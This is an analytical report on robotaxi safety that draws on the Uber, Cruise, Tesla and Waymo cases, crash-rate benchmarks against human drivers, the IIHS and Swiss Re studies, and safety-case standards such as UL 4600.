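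Five days before the crash, one manager, Robbie Miller, warned the unit's head and other executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the email also said the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and that Uber could cut the fleet by as much as 85% and still gather the safety data it needed. If Miller was right, most of Uber's volume was adding risk without producing useful knowledge.

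Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees, some of whom described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Its self-driving unit had prized miles driven without human help, which can discourage a safety driver from taking the wheel. Uber said only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since ended them.

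None of this proves that the pursuit of miles caused Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, and blamed these on an inadequate safety culture. The evidence of pressure comes mainly from employees who spoke to journalists. But the NTSB's account of the staffing change shows that Uber gave up a safeguard and got more driving in return.

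Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car now had two people in it, live monitoring of the driver's attention and working emergency brakes. Uber's safety practices had improved, while its testing volume was a small fraction of what it had been.

### Cruise, 2022 to 2024

Cruise's owner, GM, had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was aiming for $1 billion by 2025. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, at night and with no more than 30 cars. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine,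 and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

Cruise and Waymo got the same permission to grow on the same day. Within three months Cruise had lost its permits, while Waymo went on to become the country's largest operator. An outsider could not have used that permission to tell the two companies apart.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Cruise says the car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Both California regulators suspended the company's permits, as SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

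Cruise's disclosures contributed as much to the suspension as its car's actions did. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm found that Cruise had left the dragging out of its public account because of technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, but had not set out to deceive anyone, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm also described an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, similarly reports that Cruise's executives had treated regulators as adversaries. The finding on intent did not fully hold up, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given a false record to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

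The Quinn Emanuel report is limited evidence about risk appetite because it examined disclosure rather than the decision to expand. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm represented both GM and Cruise, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. If the pressure to grow came from GM, Cruise's parent company, the report is unlikely to show it.

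Crash data do not settle whether Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous either. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. These figures are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, which the researchers could not calculate for Cruise because it published too little about its mileage.

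Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine to the federal government and $112,500 to the CPUC, or about $2.1 million in all. By then GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company. The threat of fines that size would hardly change the volume an operator chooses, but losing its permits stopped Cruise's service completely. In December 2024 GM ended its funding of the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

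### Tesla's robotaxis, 2025 to 2026

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compares this with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, 3.5 collisions would be expected in 800,000 miles, and the probability of 14 or more by chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

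The gap is therefore real, but much of it may come from differences in what each figure counts. The 14 crashes include one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour and one between a stationary car and a bus. Human drivers leave many such bumps unreported. Tesla also redacted its crash descriptions, so outsiders could not sort the trivial cases from the serious ones.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 crashes without a monitor over nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, one of which put someone in hospital. The total since July 2025 is 43 crashes. Crashes without a monitor rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead argues that they rose faster than mileage.

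Tesla announced that it had reached 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July and 1 million about six weeks later, which implies roughly 500,000 by the end of July. The table uses that estimate to split the driverless record in two.

| Tesla robotaxis | Miles (approximate) | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to July 2026 | 500,000 | 9 | 56,000 |
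| Without monitors, August and September 2026 | 1.5 million | 15 | 100,000 |

Crashes became less frequent per mile as the driverless service grew, although an improvement of this size would appear by chance about one time in eight. Removing the monitors does not seem to have raised the overall crash rate. Waymo still appears to do much better under the same federal reporting rules. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) lists 68 Waymo reports from the filings for June, when Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles, or one report every 250,000 miles.

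Alvarez gives the most favourable account of Tesla's record. In both of the crashes Tesla had reported for June, another driver hit an empty, stationary robotaxi. The 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026 happened at an average of 5.9 miles per hour, and human drivers caused many of them. In five of the 43 crashes in Motorhead's count, a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, so those crashes are better evidence about the remote driving than about the software.

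When Tesla removed the monitors from its robotaxis, it accepted a good deal of uncertainty about the risk per mile but kept the number of miles small at first. The robotaxis had covered too few miles to show anything about serious injuries, and their record of minor crashes was poor. Customers had driven far more miles using a related system, but they were supervising it. In the year it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, Waymo (2020) reported more than 20 million miles on public roads. Tesla's robotaxis drove only 380,000 miles in their first six months without monitors.

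Tesla has since been lifting that limit. On 3 September it began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, and a day later NHTSA announced that it was evaluating the launch, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard. In October NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists no crashes connected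 with the complaint.

Tesla has kept growing through all this. The company may be willing to accept a lot of risk, or it may consider low-speed bumps a poor guide to serious harm. The second position would be reasonable if Tesla had separate evidence about serious harm.

### Low volume and voluntary pauses

Low volume can also reflect caution, and Waymo's history offers some support for this. In 2020, after 20 million miles on roads and 15 billion in simulation, Waymo drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. Teoh and colleagues reproduce Waymo's figures for other cities, which began at a similar level, with 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. By 2024 the totals were 20.9 million in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles.

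But low volume can have other causes. The software may not have been good enough for more rides, the cars may have cost too much, or customers may have stayed away, as many did from all taxis in 2020. In the model, an operator with a dangerous car and full liability runs few rides, but so does a reckless operator whose rides earn almost nothing. A pattern of small starts is stronger evidence than a single year of low volume. Waymo started small in Los Angeles when it already had a large service in Phoenix, so it evidently did not assume that success in one city justified the same volume in the next. First-year mileage is also low partly because a service that opens late in the year has less time to accumulate miles.

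Pauses are better evidence, because the operator gives up revenue to make them. An operator that bears much of the cost of harm should cut back when the expected harm per ride rises, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways in 2026 and suspended its Los Angeles service during the 2025 unrest. But Waymo kept growing during the school-bus investigation, perhaps because it judged the added risk to be small or because pausing across whole cities would have cost too much.

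### The case for accepting risk early

The model counts only the harm that robotaxis cause, but robotaxi rides often replace rides with human drivers, who also hurt people. If Waymo's cars crash as rarely as the company reports, expanding its service reduces harm to the extent that it replaces human driving, and "risk appetite" is a misleading name for the decision to expand.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, extended this reasoning to cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017) they compared policies that would allow automated cars onto US roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their model estimates each year's road deaths by multiplying the miles that people and automated cars drive by the death rate of each. They ran it for hundreds of possible futures, varying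 factors such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Over the first couple of decades, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over the longer term it saved more lives in every future, and in many of them more than half a million more.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where such large differences come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving. Automated cars take over 5% of driving in their first year and another 5% each year after. If they launch now, they start 10% safer than human drivers and improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. The alternative is to wait ten years and launch them when they are already 90% safer.

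| Policy and what happens | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now, cars improve steadily | 343,000 |
| Wait ten years, launch at 90% safer | 99,000 |
| Launch now, cars never get beyond 10% safer | 42,000 |
| Launch now, a scandal leads to a ten-year ban after year 3, then relaunch at 90% safer | 53,000 |

Launching early saves far more lives than waiting if the cars improve steadily, but only 64,000 of the 343,000 lives are saved in the first ten years. Most of the benefit comes later, when the cars are very good and already do more than half of the driving because they launched early. The starting level of safety hardly matters in this calculation, because so few people use the cars while they are dangerous. Cars that began 10% more dangerous than human drivers and improved by 10 points a year would still save 334,000 lives.

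The conclusion therefore reverses, and waiting saves more lives, if the early cars stop improving or if early crashes turn the public against them for long enough. Both are plausible. Uber's software still made no allowance for jaywalkers after 50,000 trips along one route, and Cruise's service ended after one crash and the company's handling of it. But Waymo's growth since then shows that those failures did not hold back the rest of the industry for a decade.

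The argument also concerns what is best for society, but operators choose their volume based on what is best for themselves. An operator might expand because its cars save lives or because its investors expect growth, and the ride count would be the same in either case. The people who bear the risk don't always share in the benefit. Herzberg, for example, was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

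Kalra and Groves also assume cars that start out 10% safer than human drivers. Waymo's reported record is better than that by a wide margin. Nobody could have claimed a 10% advantage for Uber's cars in 2018, which needed a human to take over every few miles. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so its test miles no longer replaced anyone's driving. The only remaining benefit to justify the risk was what Uber learned from the tests, and by Miller's estimate it could have learned as much with 15% of the fleet.

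## The view that only crash rates against a matched benchmark count

Waymo's collisions in Los Angeles County more than tripled, from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and the company had reported another 186 by early October 2026. Its cars drove 6.5 times as far in 2025 as in 2024, so their collisions per mile fell by half, and the higher count is not evidence that they became more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) takes the collision counts from a dashboard that the researcher Matthew Raifman and his colleagues built from government records. The rates in the table come from *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026), and the mileage comes from Waymo's published totals.

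| Waymo in Los Angeles County | Miles | Collisions | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.14 million | About 8 | 57 |
| 2024 | 5.0 million | 69 | 13.7 |
| 2025 | 32.7 million | 219 | 6.7 |
| 2026, to early October | Over 31 million (implied by the rate) | 186 | Under 6 |

People who hold the third view think a volume figure is useful only for calculations like this one. They divide harm by volume, then compare the result with what human drivers would have done on the same roads:

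harm avoided = miles driven × (human crash rate − fleet crash rate)

Given the difference between a fleet's crash rate and the benchmark's, the number of miles driven determines how much harm the fleet prevents or causes, but it doesn't show whether the fleet's rate is lower. Waymo multiplies miles by this difference when it estimates that, at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

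The human benchmark is harder to get right. Police statistics are not comparable with the Los Angeles counts, which include minor contacts that human drivers seldom report. Of the 186 collisions in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and the robotaxi was stationary in 82.

A change in reporting rules may also explain some of the recent fall in Los Angeles, if the dashboard relies on reports made under the federal order. Until June 2025, the order made companies report any property damage. They can now leave out damage of $1,000 or less, unless only one vehicle was involved or their own car hit something. Companies must still report injury crashes, and the rate of those in Los Angeles has barely fallen. Waymo's cumulative rate was 0.90 per million miles in an earlier version of its safety page and 0.86 through June 2026, against a human benchmark of 2.49.

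### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers developed their method in a series of papers. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) calculated human crash rates for the cities where Waymo operates, Chen and colleagues adjusted them for the streets its cars use, and Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied them to 56.7 million miles of driving. A wider group, including two of the IIHS researchers, wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist of good practices for such studies. Waymo explains the steps of its method on its safety page.

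Researchers begin by choosing which crashes to count. Human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes and more than half of property-damage-only crashes, so comparing every robotaxi contact with reported human crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo uses outcomes that are hard to miss: any reported injury, any airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of fault. An injury counts as serious only if the police report lists it as incapacitating or fatal, because the human figures use the same police categories.

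Proponents of this view count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with a human driver has the same crash rate as each of them, but its rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash per 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Anyone who compares a robotaxi fleet with the lower number overstates its relative crash rate by about three-quarters.

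The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Miles per crash can hide the size of an improvement. A fleet that goes from one crash every 250,000 miles to one every 500,000 has halved its crash rate. Going from 750,000 to 1 million adds the same number of miles between crashes but cuts the rate by only a quarter.

The next step is to correct for crashes that human drivers don't report. Nationally, an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so researchers divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. But it also reports an 82% reduction in airbag crashes, for which it makes no such correction.

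Waymo also excludes freeway driving and vehicles other than passenger cars from the human data. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make the benchmark crash rate too low for a fleet that has done little freeway driving.

A city-wide average can still mislead, because a taxi fleet spends more time on busy streets than most drivers do. Waymo therefore divides its service areas into small cells on a map and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there:

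matched benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of the fleet's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city-wide rate is 3.2. If a fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its matched benchmark is 6.2, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. A fleet rate of 4 would be 25% higher than the city-wide rate but 35% lower than the matched benchmark.

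Waymo can't fully match the benchmark to its own driving, because public figures for human mileage are annual averages that don't separate miles by time of day. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since human drivers crash more often late at night, and a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happens in the dark.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The table applies the same calculation to the other main outcomes.

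| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at human rates | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 | −93% |
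| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | −86% |

Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts. Nearly half of that difference comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of the predicted 404.

A count of 3 is small, but its usual 95% range, about 0.6 to 8.8, still corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Crashes may still be added to the count. Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles through June, while the dashboard's figures imply one suspected case there in 2026. That crash may have happened after June, or Waymo may not yet have received the police report. If late additions doubled the national count to 6, the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

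### The Insurance Institute's independent count

Waymo chose the outcomes and built the benchmark itself, so it matters whether outsiders get a similar answer using other methods. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported and compared the rest with ordinary police records, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

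Three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these, mostly because the crash was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no meaningful crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%, and counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

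Of these crashes, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that mode, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) ranks the study among the strongest evidence so far that driverless cars can outperform human drivers.

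| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure, which IIHS rounds to 4% in its press release, means very little. Waymo had 2 crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

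The overall human rate gives Los Angeles a lot of weight because people drive so much there, while Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix. This mismatch doesn't matter, because weighting each city by Waymo's mileage gives a human rate of 3.84 and a Waymo advantage of 67%.

The researchers' judgement is a more serious source of error. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if it had 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64, which would mean the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they dismissed as too minor. The federal data include a mention of police involvement for only 16% of all the crashes they dismissed. If that share also applies to Waymo's dismissed driverless crashes, and all the crashes in that share should have counted, Waymo's rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Doyeon Jang used a language model to apply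 a similar test for *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be 61% below the human rate.

Crashes that injured someone were 81% rarer than among human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Some types of crash had too few cases to compare. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, slightly more than human drivers would have had. The data are compatible with anything from 62% fewer such crashes to nearly four times as many. Waymo's later data are much more informative about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against 65 expected.

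### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. The figures differ largely because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction.

San Francisco's human drivers also look unusually good at avoiding minor crashes, probably because police seldom record them. People were hurt in 53% of the human crashes that IIHS counted there, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. According to Waymo, California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. If San Francisco's data had the same ratio of these crashes to injury crashes as Los Angeles's, Waymo's overall advantage in the IIHS data would be about 47% rather than 35%. With Phoenix's ratio it would be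 65%, though that figure may be too high, because Arizona requires police reports for damage above $300 and California only above $1,000.

In June 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its safety page, citing this flaw in California's data, but kept them in its downloadable files. The reason is sound, but the change also removed a less favorable comparison. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's crash rate had been 55% below the benchmark for police-reported crashes and 80% below it for injury crashes.

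The rest of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark for injuries. IIHS used police figures without correcting for unreported crashes, so the table below divides the IIHS rates by 0.68, as Waymo does with its own benchmark rates.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
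| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks agree almost perfectly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, although different people built them. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. IIHS used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which were mostly in San Francisco itself during the study. This difference probably explains most of the gap, but 3.6 is a large factor for one adjustment.

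With the corrected IIHS benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark is the better match in principle, because crowded streets have more crashes. Anyone who distrusts it can still conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, but should treat the 90% as less certain than the figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles. Researchers can test the adjustment because Waymo publishes its mileage and the human crash counts for each cell.

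### Which human drivers to compare with

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive next to those of new cars with modern driver-assistance features. A sober, attentive person could also object that a system safer than the average driver may not be safer than they are.

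Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on traffic as it is, including drunk drivers. Safety researchers use the same kind of comparison for technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, but point out that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a system "safe".

Public data don't show how many miles sober people drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them. But we can estimate how much better than average drivers would have to be to match Waymo. If careful drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver, they would have had 29 over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's 3 would still be 90% fewer. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes is 82% below average, and would be 64% below the rate of drivers who had half the average number. Some people may well be careful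 enough to match Waymo's injury rate. The case for Waymo against good drivers is weaker for minor crashes, because a group with 68% fewer crashes than average would match its rate in the IIHS study.

Insurance claims provide direct evidence about newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Other people file these claims for harm they blame on the insured driver, so the study partly accounts for fault, unlike crash counts.

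| Waymo's claims compared with | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | −86% | −90% |

The percentages imply that people in the newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall, a small improvement compared with Waymo's. If newer cars reduced injury crashes by the same proportion, Waymo's 82% advantage would fall to about 78%. Swiss Re's study is less independent than the IIHS one, since Waymo employees took part in it, but insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

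For a passenger, the most relevant comparison may be with taxi and Uber drivers, but Waymo says no public source provides both crashes and mileage for these drivers across the range of outcomes it measures.

### Empty cars

Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside, which reduces the number of people who could be injured in a crash. Of the 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Four-fifths of those caused only property damage, compared with just over half of the crashes with people in the Waymo.

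Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison of injury rates. Among the more serious crashes in the federal data, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with someone aboard, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap.

Empty seats affect how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied, and its injury crashes had increased in the proportion that Jang's figures suggest, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% fewer than human drivers. The estimate is rough, partly because cars with passengers may use different routes at different times. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so its 82% reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats explain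 only a small part of its advantage.

A crash rate per mile also counts Waymo's empty miles the same as its miles with a passenger, though only the latter clearly replace a journey someone would have made anyway. Waymo had a passenger aboard for about 54% of its California miles, so it drove 1.85 miles for each mile with a passenger. If every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, Waymo's service would have reduced injury crashes by about 67% per mile with a passenger, not 82%. If they would have taken an Uber or Lyft that drove empty 40% of the time, the reduction would be about 80%. Passengers who would otherwise have taken a train add driving without replacing any, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. At Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced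 before injury crashes increased.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

These calculations all need mileage, which only Waymo publishes in enough detail. Jang wanted to include the other operators, so he instead compared how likely each type of crash was once a crash had happened. He used 828 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes.

Two differences appeared under every definition of a serious crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

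These figures are shares of crashes, so they can't show that robotaxis crash less often. A fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix. But the shares are consistent with Waymo's own figures, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes have two of the largest reductions per mile. The evidence for turning crashes is weaker, because the federal data can't be used to check how accurately the language model identified them.

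Rear-end crashes show most clearly how the two methods complement each other. For every 100 serious crashes in which someone ran into the back of a driverless car, Jang found only about 12 in which the driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the numbers are equal. Crash shares alone can't rule out that some robotaxis were hit because they braked abruptly. The IIHS rates help here. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars, although the sample was small enough that there might be no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

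Jang also found that relying on the companies' descriptions can obscure which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, working from the company's text, recognised this in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison. The IIHS researchers read similar company-written descriptions, so their judgements about which vehicle caused a crash deserve less confidence than their count of crashes.

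### Harm that causes no collision

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks a road or delays an ambulance may hurt someone without hitting anything, and no crash rate will include that harm.

When Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, it counts a crash in which another car hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road. But if a driver swerves around the stopped Waymo and hits someone else, Waymo excludes the crash, even if it had to report it to the government, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. The exclusion makes for a fair match, but it would hide a real difference if robotaxis obstruct traffic more often than human drivers do.

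Waymo's reported 55 fewer serious-injury crashes amount to one for every 4.9 million miles. To cancel that benefit, blocked roads would have to cause an additional serious injury about every nine days at the fleet's current mileage. Injuries from secondary crashes would probably attract attention at that rate. Harm from a delayed ambulance is harder to trace, because a patient who dies might have died anyway. Cities could measure it by recording how long robotaxis hold up emergency vehicles and comparing that with the delays human drivers cause.

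### Where a matched rate stops applying

A benchmark matched to the roads a fleet uses today applies only to those roads. Raifman thinks robotaxis are probably safer than human drivers where they now operate, but doesn't think researchers can assume the same for all driving conditions. For example, neither Waymo's data nor its human benchmark includes much driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for other companies or for the cities Waymo enters next.

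Comparing crash rates with a matched benchmark also requires enough miles for crashes to be expected. A new service has too few miles, as Tesla did at 380,000. A company about to remove the safety driver for the first time has no driverless crash rate, so it has to base that decision on other evidence.

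## The view that safety must be argued from engineering evidence

Many safety engineers think that someone has to judge whether each new software release will be safe enough before it is deployed, because it has no driving record on its first day. The record can only show later whether that judgment was right. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, is a prominent advocate of this view.

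Waymo partly agrees. On the page where it publishes its crash-reduction figures, Waymo writes that their goal is "not to establish what is or is not a reasonable level of safety". It treats them as "retrospective validation" of a judgement it made using its safety case and internal approval rules. Koopman and Waymo disagree mainly about how far a good average safety record can make up for bad driving in particular situations.

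### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, putting the broadest claim at the top and breaking it into narrower ones until a test or an analysis can support each directly. The argument explains why the broad claim follows from the narrow ones.

In an invented example, a robotaxi service must handle school buses. The top claim is that its cars put children getting on or off a bus at no more risk than a careful human driver would.

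| Narrower claim | Evidence before release | What operating data can add |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus and its warning signals in all the conditions in which it drives | Tests on sensor recordings that the software was not trained on, and on a track with a real bus | Buses the car missed, if someone else recorded them |
| It stops in time and waits until the signals are off | Simulations that vary speed, distance and traffic | Illegal passes per encounter |
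| If it can't read the signals, it assumes that children are crossing | Tests with dirty or broken lights | How often this happens and how long it delays traffic |
| The company learns of any violation within a day and can keep its cars away from buses | Practice drills and a map of bus stops | The actual delay between violation and response |

The argument is that a car will pass a loading bus only if it fails to detect the bus, misreads the signals or moves despite them. The first three claims address these failures, and the fourth is that the harm would be limited if one of those claims were false.

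Operating data also show how often the cars meet buses, which the company needs in order to convert a failure rate per encounter into expected harm. But the data can't support the release of software that has not yet driven, and they accumulate slowly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass a loading bus less than once in 10,000 encounters, the company would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If it has 200 cars in the city and each meets one loading bus per school day, that would take 150 school days, and the company will probably have changed the software by then.

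A safety case can also omit a danger. None of the four claims covers a child who runs back for a dropped bag after the bus driver switches off the signals. More evidence for the existing claims would not reveal the gap.

### UL 4600 and its safety performance indicators

California has made a safety case part of its permit rules. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories developed with Koopman, provides criteria for judging a safety case. It lists many topics for a safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended, and describes common pitfalls. Its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

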